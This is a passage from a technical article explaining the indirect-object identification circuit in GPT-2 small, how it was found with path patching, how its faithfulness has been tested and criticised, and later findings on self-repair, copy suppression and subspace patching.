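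Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated another 100,000 sentences the same way and got a similar result, with 884 errors.

The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, presumably because the sentence can also continue with words like "the" or "his". Comparing the logits of the two names leaves out these alternatives. The circuit therefore explains how the model predicts one name over the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

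Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

"Interpretability in the Wild" first found the attention heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. It didn't guess in advance which heads were responsible for each step.

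### Path patching

This search requires distinguishing direct effects from indirect ones. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 2 directly and by another 1 through a later head that uses its output. Ordinary activation patching replaces the head's output for every later component, so the logit difference falls by 3. Path patching can measure the direct effect of 2 separately.

The method compares each original sentence with a version that has three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This version has the same grammar but no repeated name, and so no single right answer. The researcher chooses a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value of a later head, or the final residual stream from which the model computes its logits. There are four runs of the model:

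1. Run the model on the three-name sentence and save its activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save those activations too.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the three-name sentence. Hold every other head at its saved output from the original sentence, and let the model recompute its MLP layers. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
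4. Run the original sentence one last time, changing only the receiver, which takes the recorded value. The model recomputes everything after it as usual.

The effect of the path is how much the logit difference changes from a normal run to the fourth run. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of sentences. If the logit difference falls a lot, the sender was passing the receiver information that helps the model choose the right name.

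Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks any route to the receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so "direct" here means "without another attention head in between".

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, later extended the method to test any set of paths through a network. They point out that localising a behaviour identifies which parts matter, not what those parts compute. Wang and colleagues had addressed this by running separate experiments after each search on the heads it found. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to begin with coarser patching, such as patching whole layers, and to use path patching last, but GPT-2 small has few enough heads to test them all at every stage.

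### Heads that write the answer

The first search used the final residual stream as the receiver and tested each head at END. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.)

Wang and colleagues called these three heads name movers, because they seemed to attend to the right name and copy it to the output. On average, the heads put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more attention a head gave a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

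That correlation comes from sentences where the model is doing the task, so the researchers also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. This shows what the head would write if it attended only to that name. The copy score is the share of cases in which the name was among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

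Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name mover heads, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix and recomputed the copy score, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

It is strange that some heads work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, since confident mistakes greatly increase the loss during training.

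### Heads that steer the name movers

A head that copies whatever it attends to will give the right answer only if it attends to the right name, so Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend. The indirect object comes before the subject's name is repeated, and each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The key at the indirect object's position therefore cannot contain the information that John appears again later. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the query at END because it can contain that information.

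The keys sometimes matter too, although this was a sensible place to look. Zhang and colleagues traced 137 sentences in which GPT-2 small predicts the wrong name but the circuit predicts the right one. In 35 of them, changing only the name movers' keys at the indirect object's position made the circuit repeat the model's mistake.

Patching the paths from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 to the name movers' queries lowered the logit difference substantially. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to the indirect object. They called the four S-inhibition heads because the heads normally reduce attention to the subject.

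### The token signal and the position signal

S-inhibition heads mostly attend from END to S2, which received 0.51 of their attention on average. They could pass on two kinds of information from S2. A token signal would reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John" wherever it occurs, and a position signal would reduce their attention to the place where the subject first appeared, whatever name is there.

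In an ordinary sentence the two signals agree. To separate them, Wang and colleagues saved the outputs of the S-inhibition heads on altered sentences and inserted them into the model's run on the original sentence. The table illustrates the six combinations, with "Mary and John ... John" as the original. The first row is the baseline, and the last column comes from a formula the researchers fitted to the results.

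| Sentence supplying the S-inhibition output | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John ... John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Anna and Tom ... Tom | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary ... Mary | Inverted | Original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary ... John | Original | Inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Tom and Anna ... Tom | Unrelated | Inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 |
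| Mary and John ... Mary | Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Inverting the token signal alone halves the logit difference, but Mary's logit stays higher than John's. Inverting the position signal alone makes John's logit higher. With both inverted, John's logit exceeds Mary's by almost as much as Mary's originally exceeded John's. Because the researchers changed the output of only four heads, this is strong evidence that those heads control which name the model predicts.

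The formula is

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each $S$ is 1 for an original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal therefore counts for more than twice as much as the token signal. The mean error is about 7% of the baseline. All six measured values are higher than the formula gives, by 0.28 on average, so adding a small constant preference for the right name would improve the fit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the formula as part of its reference account of the task.

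Wang and colleagues could not determine exactly what the position signal represents. Lengthening the start of the sentence had no effect (3.57 against 3.56), so the signal does not depend on absolute position. They expected it to represent the distance between S1 and S2. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found instead that it indicates whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and" (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024).

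### Heads that detect the repeated name

The position signal points to S1, but the S-inhibition heads attend to S2. Some earlier head must therefore have brought information about S1 to S2's position. Wang and colleagues searched for it by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, because the values had the most influence. Patching four heads at S2 clearly lowered the logit difference.

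Two of the heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 back to S1. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads and tested them on a sequence of 100 random tokens repeated once. Both were among the three heads in the model that attended most strongly from a token to its earlier copy, so they seem to detect repeated tokens in general, not just repeated names.

The other two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend from S2 to the token after S1, as an induction head would. In the example, they attend from the second "John" to "went". On the repeated random tokens, both passed Olsson and colleagues' two-part behavioural test. They were among the five heads with the strongest prefix matching and among the 20 that contributed most to predicting the next token.

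An induction head normally depends on a previous-token head, so the researchers also searched for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at the token after S1. They found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which scored highest for attending to the previous token in the random sequences. A similar search on the induction heads' queries found no significant effect. GPT-2 small therefore appears to use the standard pair of heads in these sentences rather than the second route, in which an earlier head passes a position through the query.

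The S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared, whereas ordinary induction would raise the logit of "went" after the second "John". The finding by Kissane and colleagues suggests how this could work. The token after S1 is "and" if the subject is the first name in the sentence, and usually a verb if it is the second, so a head that attends there can distinguish the two cases.

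Wang and colleagues confirmed the source of the position signal by patching the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads together. When the patched outputs came from sentences with an altered position signal, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as it did from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. The figure was below 8% for outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, so the duplicate-token and induction heads supply almost none of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may get that signal directly from S2, where the name itself is in the residual stream.

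There is less evidence for these labels than for the name movers. Wang and colleagues said they ran out of time to check in the weights whether duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy position information, or to repeat the weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had done for induction heads.

The researchers also added three heads to the circuit, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, that affect the S-inhibition heads through their keys. These three have less clear attention patterns, so the researchers called them "fuzzy" duplicate-token and induction heads. For example, head 5.8 puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the token after S1, and head 0.10 did not stand out in the random-token test for duplicate-token heads.

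### Knocking out the name movers

Most of the classes contain several heads that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three they had found all at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences from the same template with three different names. Averaging over the original sentences would have kept some helpful information, since they all contain a repeated name.

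Without its main name movers, the model's logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected. The researchers repeated the first path-patching search on the damaged model and found that other heads were compensating. Several heads that had previously made a small positive contribution now made a large one. The negative name movers also became less negative, and one of them, head 10.7, now contributed to the right answer.

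Wang and colleagues selected eight of the new contributors and called them backup name mover heads. Despite the shared name, these heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four attend and write much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the subject's first occurrence and copies it, and head 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively.

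The selection was also somewhat arbitrary. The researchers kept every head that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class. They reported that the exact choice made little difference to how the circuit behaves. With these eight, the circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | After S1 | Record that the subject's name came just before |
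| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | Attend to S1 and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | Attend to the token after S1 and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | Copy the indirect object to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | Lower the logits of names they attend to |
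| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues gives the number of heads as 28, but the full paper lists these 26.

The search was poorly suited to finding backup heads, because path patching on the intact model, like other noising experiments, gives a low rank to heads that matter only after the model is damaged. Ablation can find these heads, but it changes the model, so the researcher has to decide whether they belong in an explanation of its normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues included them. They guessed, but did not test, that the heads compensate for damage because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours a model that still works without those parts.

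### What the circuit leaves out

Wang and colleagues restricted the search to attention heads because only these move information between positions, but they also briefly tested the MLP layers. Knocking out the first MLP layer made the model prefer the wrong name. Knocking out any one of the other 11 made little difference, but knocking out all 11 together lowered the logit difference from about 3.6 to −1.1, so the model again preferred the wrong name.

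The task depends on the MLP layers, though no single later layer is responsible. When researchers run the circuit by itself, they knock out the other attention heads but leave every MLP layer working. The 26-head circuit therefore describes how information about the names travels through the model, but not how much the MLP layers process it along the way.

Wang and colleagues also did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, though their search showed what information the heads collect there. Both this gap and the previous one are among the open questions that Nanda collected from the paper's authors in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*. Arthur Conmy, one of those authors, added that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, does the task through a combination of MLP layers, so a search restricted to attention heads might have found much less there.

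### Sentences that mislead the model

Wang and colleagues evaluated the finished circuit on three numerical criteria, faithfulness, completeness and minimality. They also tried to predict from the circuit when the model would fail. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, it should make mistakes when both names are repeated. To test this, they inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the original, so that Mary's name also appears twice before the model answers.

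An extra sentence could confuse the model for other reasons, so "Interpretability in the Wild" includes a control set in which the added sentence mentions the subject again.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

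The control sentences made the task slightly easier, so the added length was not the problem. The circuit-based prediction was right about the direction of the effect. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that such simple examples "could have been found without our circuit with enough effort".

They also did not fully understand why the examples work. In the misleading sentences, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2. Neither the original sentences nor the three-name versions repeat the indirect object, so the experiments that identified the circuit could not have shown this.

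The three-step algorithm also doesn't explain the model's successes on these sentences. Taken literally, it would drop both names and have nothing left to output. GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 77% of the time, so it must use some information that the algorithm doesn't include.

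## How well the indirect-object circuit passes tests of faithfulness

Wang and colleagues tested whether the 26 heads in their circuit, each with a plausible role, gave a good account of what GPT-2 small does. They knocked out every attention head outside the circuit and compared the remaining logit difference with the full model's. They set three criteria for this comparison, and the circuit failed the hardest test of one of them.

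### Three criteria and a toy model

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit's heads work normally:

$$F(C) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(C(X);X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is a random sentence from the templates, and $f$ is the logit difference for that sentence. $C \setminus K$ is what remains of the circuit after the researchers also knock out a set of heads $K$. The criteria are:

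- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other heads in it for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Wang and colleagues explain the second and third criteria with a toy model. It contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and gives the right answer if either one works (an OR operation). The model scores 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong.

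A researcher who finds only $C_1$ will measure perfect faithfulness, since $C_1$ alone and the full model both score 1. Setting $K = C_1$ exposes the omission of $C_2$. With $K$ removed from both, the proposed circuit is empty and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 1.

Now suppose the researcher includes both circuits. Removing one part of $C_1$ makes no difference, because $C_2$ alone still gives a score of 1, so a test that removes parts one at a time would make every part look unnecessary. The minimality criterion avoids this by letting the researcher knock out $C_2$ first. After that, removing any part of $C_1$ takes the score from 1 to 0.

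### What the circuit scored

The full model's average logit difference is 3.56, and the circuit's differs from it by 0.46, or 13%. Wang and colleagues therefore reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small differences between the circuit and the model. They then used a greedy search, which builds $K$ one head at a time, choosing each from ten random candidates. The search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of these sets consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mix classes, the researchers could not tell from them what the circuit was missing.

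To test minimality, the researchers usually chose $K$, the set of other heads to knock out, from the same class as the head being tested. With three of the four S-inhibition heads knocked out, the circuit's logit difference is 1.01. Knocking out the fourth, head 8.10, lowers it to 0.24, a drop equal to 22% of the full model's logit difference. The backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 each contribute only about 0.04. Every head contributes at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but this is a low bar, especially as the researchers could search for the $K$ that gave each head the largest effect.

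They also tested a smaller, "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup and negative name movers and the fuzzy heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so by faithfulness alone it is a better explanation than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads.

Without the three main name movers, the full model can still use its backup heads to copy the name, but the naïve circuit has no other heads that can do so. Knocking out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads was therefore enough to show that the naïve circuit is incomplete, while the 26-head circuit passed both tests. The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search, which shows that the 26-head circuit is also missing something but not that it is better than the naïve one.

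### How the ablation changes the score

The figure of 87% also depends on how the researchers ran the circuit. For *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, another group repeated the test and varied the procedure:

| Original procedure | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Knock out whole heads | Cut individual connections between components | Substantially higher |
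| Insert an average activation | Insert an activation from one other sentence | Lower |
| Treat token positions separately | Ablate at every position | Lower |
| Average over about seven sentences per template | Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Pool both orders of the names | Use only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher than with the indirect object first |
| Divide the circuit's average by the model's | Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

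The first alternative matters most because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, and cutting connections tests that description most closely. When token positions were treated separately, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favours the right name more strongly than the model's does, which is also a failure to match the model. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%, which would have made the circuit look worthless.

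Zhang and colleagues later measured the same 26 heads with three kinds of ablation, on a scale where 0 is the score with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's score. The circuit scored 0.956 with average activations, 0.644 with activations from another sentence, and 0.906 with constants trained to make the circuit's output resemble the model's. The difference between the first two scores comes entirely from the ablation. Wang and colleagues used a different scale, so their 87% is not directly comparable with the 0.956.

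The choice in the last row of the table can change the result substantially, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

The percentage for a single sentence can be absurdly large when the model barely favors one name over the other. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000% of the model's. The group found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. More worryingly, the percentages for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 points, which a few outliers can't explain. The circuit matches the model well on average but often doesn't on individual sentences.

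More fundamentally, no single ablation is correct because the choice of ablation can change which connections the circuit needs. The group illustrated this with a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so that the right circuit is known in advance. The program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". One connection in the model supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Swapping in an activation from another input leaves the information unchanged, so the circuit can omit the connection.

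Mean and zero ablation both give reasonable answers, but for different tasks. With zero ablation, the indirect-object task would also include recognising that a name should come next.

### Tests against chance

Even with a fixed procedure, it is hard to know whether 87% is impressive without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the question into a set of statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

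- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the model about as often as it does worse. They allowed anything between 40% and 60% of inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- Minimality: every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection known to be irrelevant. To get irrelevant connections, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of cutting them again.

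They applied the tests to six circuits. Two belonged to compiled models like the one above, and four had been found in trained transformers: the indirect-object circuit, an induction circuit, one for completing the documentation of a Python function, and one for "greater-than" sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next two digits should be above 73.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
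|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled models (two circuits) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

(The last entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues list the circuit as minimal in their main results and as not minimal in an appendix.)

The indirect-object circuit outperformed the full model on 24% of sentences. This is well below 40%, although the other three circuits from trained models scored only 3% to 10%. About a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness, which is consistent with the tiny contributions Wang and colleagues had measured for some backup heads.

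These tests are strict, since a circuit fails the third if it has a single unnecessary connection. Shi and colleagues therefore added two easier tests that compare a circuit with random circuits. The indirect-object circuit passed both. It was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, presumably because even a random circuit that large usually lacks something essential. Knocking out the indirect-object circuit also did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size.

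However, the second result is less reliable than it looks. When the researchers did the knockouts with activations from altered sentences, knocking out the indirect-object circuit changed the model's behaviour more than knocking out the entire model did. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

The passes in the table also call for caution, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the researchers fail to detect a problem, and they did not study how often a bad circuit would pass. The induction circuit was tested on only 40 stretches of text, so the researchers could have missed a weak dependence. That circuit also came from a two-layer model. There is equally good evidence that the indirect-object circuit is far from a random selection of parts and that it isn't the self-contained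 mechanism an ideal circuit would be.

### Sentences the model gets wrong

GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the subject in more than 99% of the sentences, so its mistakes hardly affect an average. Zhang and colleagues separately measured how often a circuit and the model rank the same name higher when the model is right (correct agreement) and when it is wrong (error agreement). To agree with an error, the circuit must also rank the subject higher.

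The tests covered the 26-head circuit and circuits from three automatic search methods, using all 884 errors among 100,000 sentences and a sample of 10,000 correct answers. The first three columns of figures give results for mean ablation, and the last two give results for replacing activations with those from another sentence.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Correct (other sentence) | Errors (other sentence) |
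|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Under mean ablation, every circuit agrees with the model on at least 97.3% of the sentences the model gets right, but on no more than 41.7% of those the model gets wrong. The automatic methods compared each candidate circuit's predictions with the model's rather than with the right answers, including on sentences the model got wrong.

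A second set of 26,000 sentences shows how this can stay hidden. The model got 225 of them wrong and 25,775 right. On this set the manual circuit had 99.34% correct agreement and 14.22% error agreement, which works out as follows:

- When the model was right, the circuit agreed about 25,605 times and disagreed about 170 times.
- When the model was wrong, the circuit agreed 32 times and disagreed 193 times.

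The circuit therefore matched GPT-2 small on 25,637 of 26,000 sentences (98.6%) but did not reproduce 193 of the model's 225 errors. A rule that always picks the right name would match the model more often, on all 25,775 sentences the model got right (99.1% of the total), without explaining anything about the model.

### Recovering the errors

The information behind the missing errors could be spread across the model or concentrated in a few heads that Wang and colleagues left out. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position, and selected 63. With these additions, error agreement on the 26,000 sentences rose from 14.2% (32 errors) to 75.1% (169 errors), while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%.

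The larger circuit matched the model on 137 more of the sentences the model got wrong, but on 106 fewer of those it got right. Overall agreement therefore rose by 31 sentences, from 98.6% to 98.7%. Judged by that total alone, there was almost no reason to add 63 parts to the 26-part circuit.

The researchers chose the additions for their effect on errors, so they needed to check that other changes wouldn't have worked as well. Random additions with the same structure gave error agreement between 17% and 41%. Pushing every prediction of the original circuit slightly towards the subject gave 20%, with the same loss of correct answers. So the particular heads matter, although the random results suggest that restoring almost any part of the model helps somewhat.

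Zhang and colleagues then traced the 137 recovered errors. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and Courtney "gave a bone to", and the model wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". The object, "bone", should be irrelevant to the choice of name, but when the researchers replaced the information that the added heads take from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they made the same replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared.

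The object therefore seems to affect the choice of name partly through the S-inhibition heads. In a separate test, the researchers inserted the altered signal that these heads carry from S2 into the original circuit's name movers. This reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. The original heads can make the model's mistakes if they receive the right input, but the original circuit cuts off that input. Zhang and colleagues don't know what about an object causes this effect.

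### How much the missing errors count against the circuit

Some of the gap could come from errors where the model favors the wrong name by a small margin, because a slight inaccuracy in the circuit is then enough to reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing errors with correct answers that had similarly small margins. For the manual circuit under mean ablation, agreement on correct answers fell only to 94.9%, while agreement on errors was 14.8%, so small margins explain little of the gap. They explain more when the ablation uses activations from another sentence, where agreement fell to 71.3% on correct answers and was 40.0% on errors. The gap vanished in some of the multiple-choice science tasks they tested.

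The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce wrong answers less often than right ones either. In one of the science tasks, errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the right choices and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. But for the Python documentation task, one automatically found circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers under mean ablation.

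One could argue in defence of Wang and colleagues that they set out to explain how GPT-2 small does the task, and that an odd influence from the word "bone" is not part of doing it. I think this defence is fair for the three-step algorithm but weaker for the circuit as an account of the model, because the same name movers and S-inhibition heads also produce the errors. Anyone using a circuit to find out why a model fails needs the circuit to fail in the same cases.

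Zhang and colleagues call error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. In one science task, they raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8%, and also improved correct agreement, just by adding a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer. This made the circuit's output more like the model's without identifying anything the model computes. The test also can't be used when a model makes no errors, and they traced only one circuit in detail. In a fresh check on 5,200 sentences, the 63 additions lowered correct agreement by 0.85 percentage points, exceeding the researchers' limit of half a point.

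### A stricter standard

Researchers learned from the indirect-object case to state in advance, as formulas, what would count against a circuit, and to publish the results when the circuit fell short. Later groups have kept this approach and asked for more detail. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* recommends describing the ablation precisely and reporting the worst cases as well as the average. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting correct and error agreement separately at several circuit sizes.

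The size of the circuit can depend heavily on the faithfulness score required. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained GPT-2 small on another billion tokens of text and used an automatic method to find circuits for the indirect-object task. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, 90% took 4,000, and 95% took 16,000, about half of the total. Elimadi tested only a coarse series of sizes, and the method may not find the smallest possible circuit.

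## What later work changed in the account of the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues could only guess why backup heads take over from ablated name movers, and why two other heads lower the model's score for the right answer. They also tested the circuit almost entirely on sentences from 15 templates. Later researchers followed up on all three points, mostly in GPT-2 small.

### Why other heads make up for ablated ones

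The guess about backup heads was that the model learned to compensate for missing parts because it was trained with dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues looked for the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, using a fact-recall task. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, lowered it less. Self-repair, as researchers now call this, therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout could still make it stronger in GPT-2.

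Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models while the models read ordinary text. Suppose a head directly adds $d$ to the logit of the correct token. If nothing else reacted, ablating the head would lower that logit by $d$. If the logit actually changes by $\Delta$, the amount of self-repair is

$$r = \Delta + d$$

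For example, if a head contributes 2 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.5. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair on ordinary text is usually incomplete and varies a lot between prompts. Sometimes it overshoots, and the logit ends up higher than before the ablation.

Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct token's logit is 20, that the head contributes 2 of it, and that the stream's size falls from 10 to 9.7 without the head. The remaining 18 becomes $18 \times 10/9.7 \approx 18.6$, which restores more than a quarter of the loss although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and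 Nanda found that rescaling can restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. They traced another part of the repair to small groups of MLP neurons that normally lower the correct token's logit and do so less after the ablation.

It is still unclear why models repair themselves after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer improves the prediction already in the residual stream. Later layers would then correct an error caused by an ablation much as they correct any other poor prediction.

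Self-repair makes a small drop after ablation hard to interpret. GPT-2 small lost only 5% of its logit difference when the three main name mover heads were ablated, even though those heads produce most of the answer when they are present. Measuring a component's direct effect as well as the drop can show whether the component does little or other components make up for its loss.

Path patching avoids some of the problem because it holds the other heads at their original outputs, so they cannot compensate. But Wang and colleagues let the model recompute its MLP layers and rescaling steps, which can also compensate, so their estimates of direct effects may be somewhat too low.

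### What the negative name movers do

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text. They found that it mainly lowers the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that have already appeared in the text. It does this by attending to the earlier appearance.

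In the phrase "All's fair in love and", heads that copy recent words may promote "love", which would be a poor continuation. Head 10.7 suppresses "love", making "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues also found this mechanism in the weights. The head's QK circuit matches the token the model is about to predict with the same token earlier in the text, and its OV circuit then lowers that token's logit.

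To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything it does except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model. They compared this change with the change from mean-ablating the whole head:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. The remaining 23% could include other functions or details of copy suppression that the description leaves out.

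In the indirect-object task, the name movers promote "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. This broadly supports the original guess, since McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression brings the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. But the label "negative name mover" describes only what the head does on sentences about names. The head would also suppress any other word the model was about to copy.

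McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression also explains 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task, so some of what looked like backup for the name movers was reduced suppression. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and head 10.7 subtracts 1. Without the name movers, the head has little to suppress and might subtract nothing, so the logit difference falls by 2 instead of 3.

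### Patching a single direction

A head or layer can carry several signals at once, so researchers also patch single directions within an activation. If patching one direction changes the model's answer as expected, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the relevant information there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this can be wrong in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

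Consider an activation with two coordinates, $h = (h_1, h_2)$. The first records which name is the subject, as 1 or −1, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second does affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. So $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant, and this part of the model plays no role in the answer. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher replaces only the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of another activation $h'$:

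$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\,v$$

If $h = (1, 0)$ and $h' = (-1, 0)$, the possible patches have these results:

| What the researcher patches | New activation | Change in $h_2$, which affects the output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |

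Only the diagonal patch has an effect. It takes the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected coordinate and moves part of it into the dormant one. The resulting activation, (0, −1), never occurs when the model runs normally.

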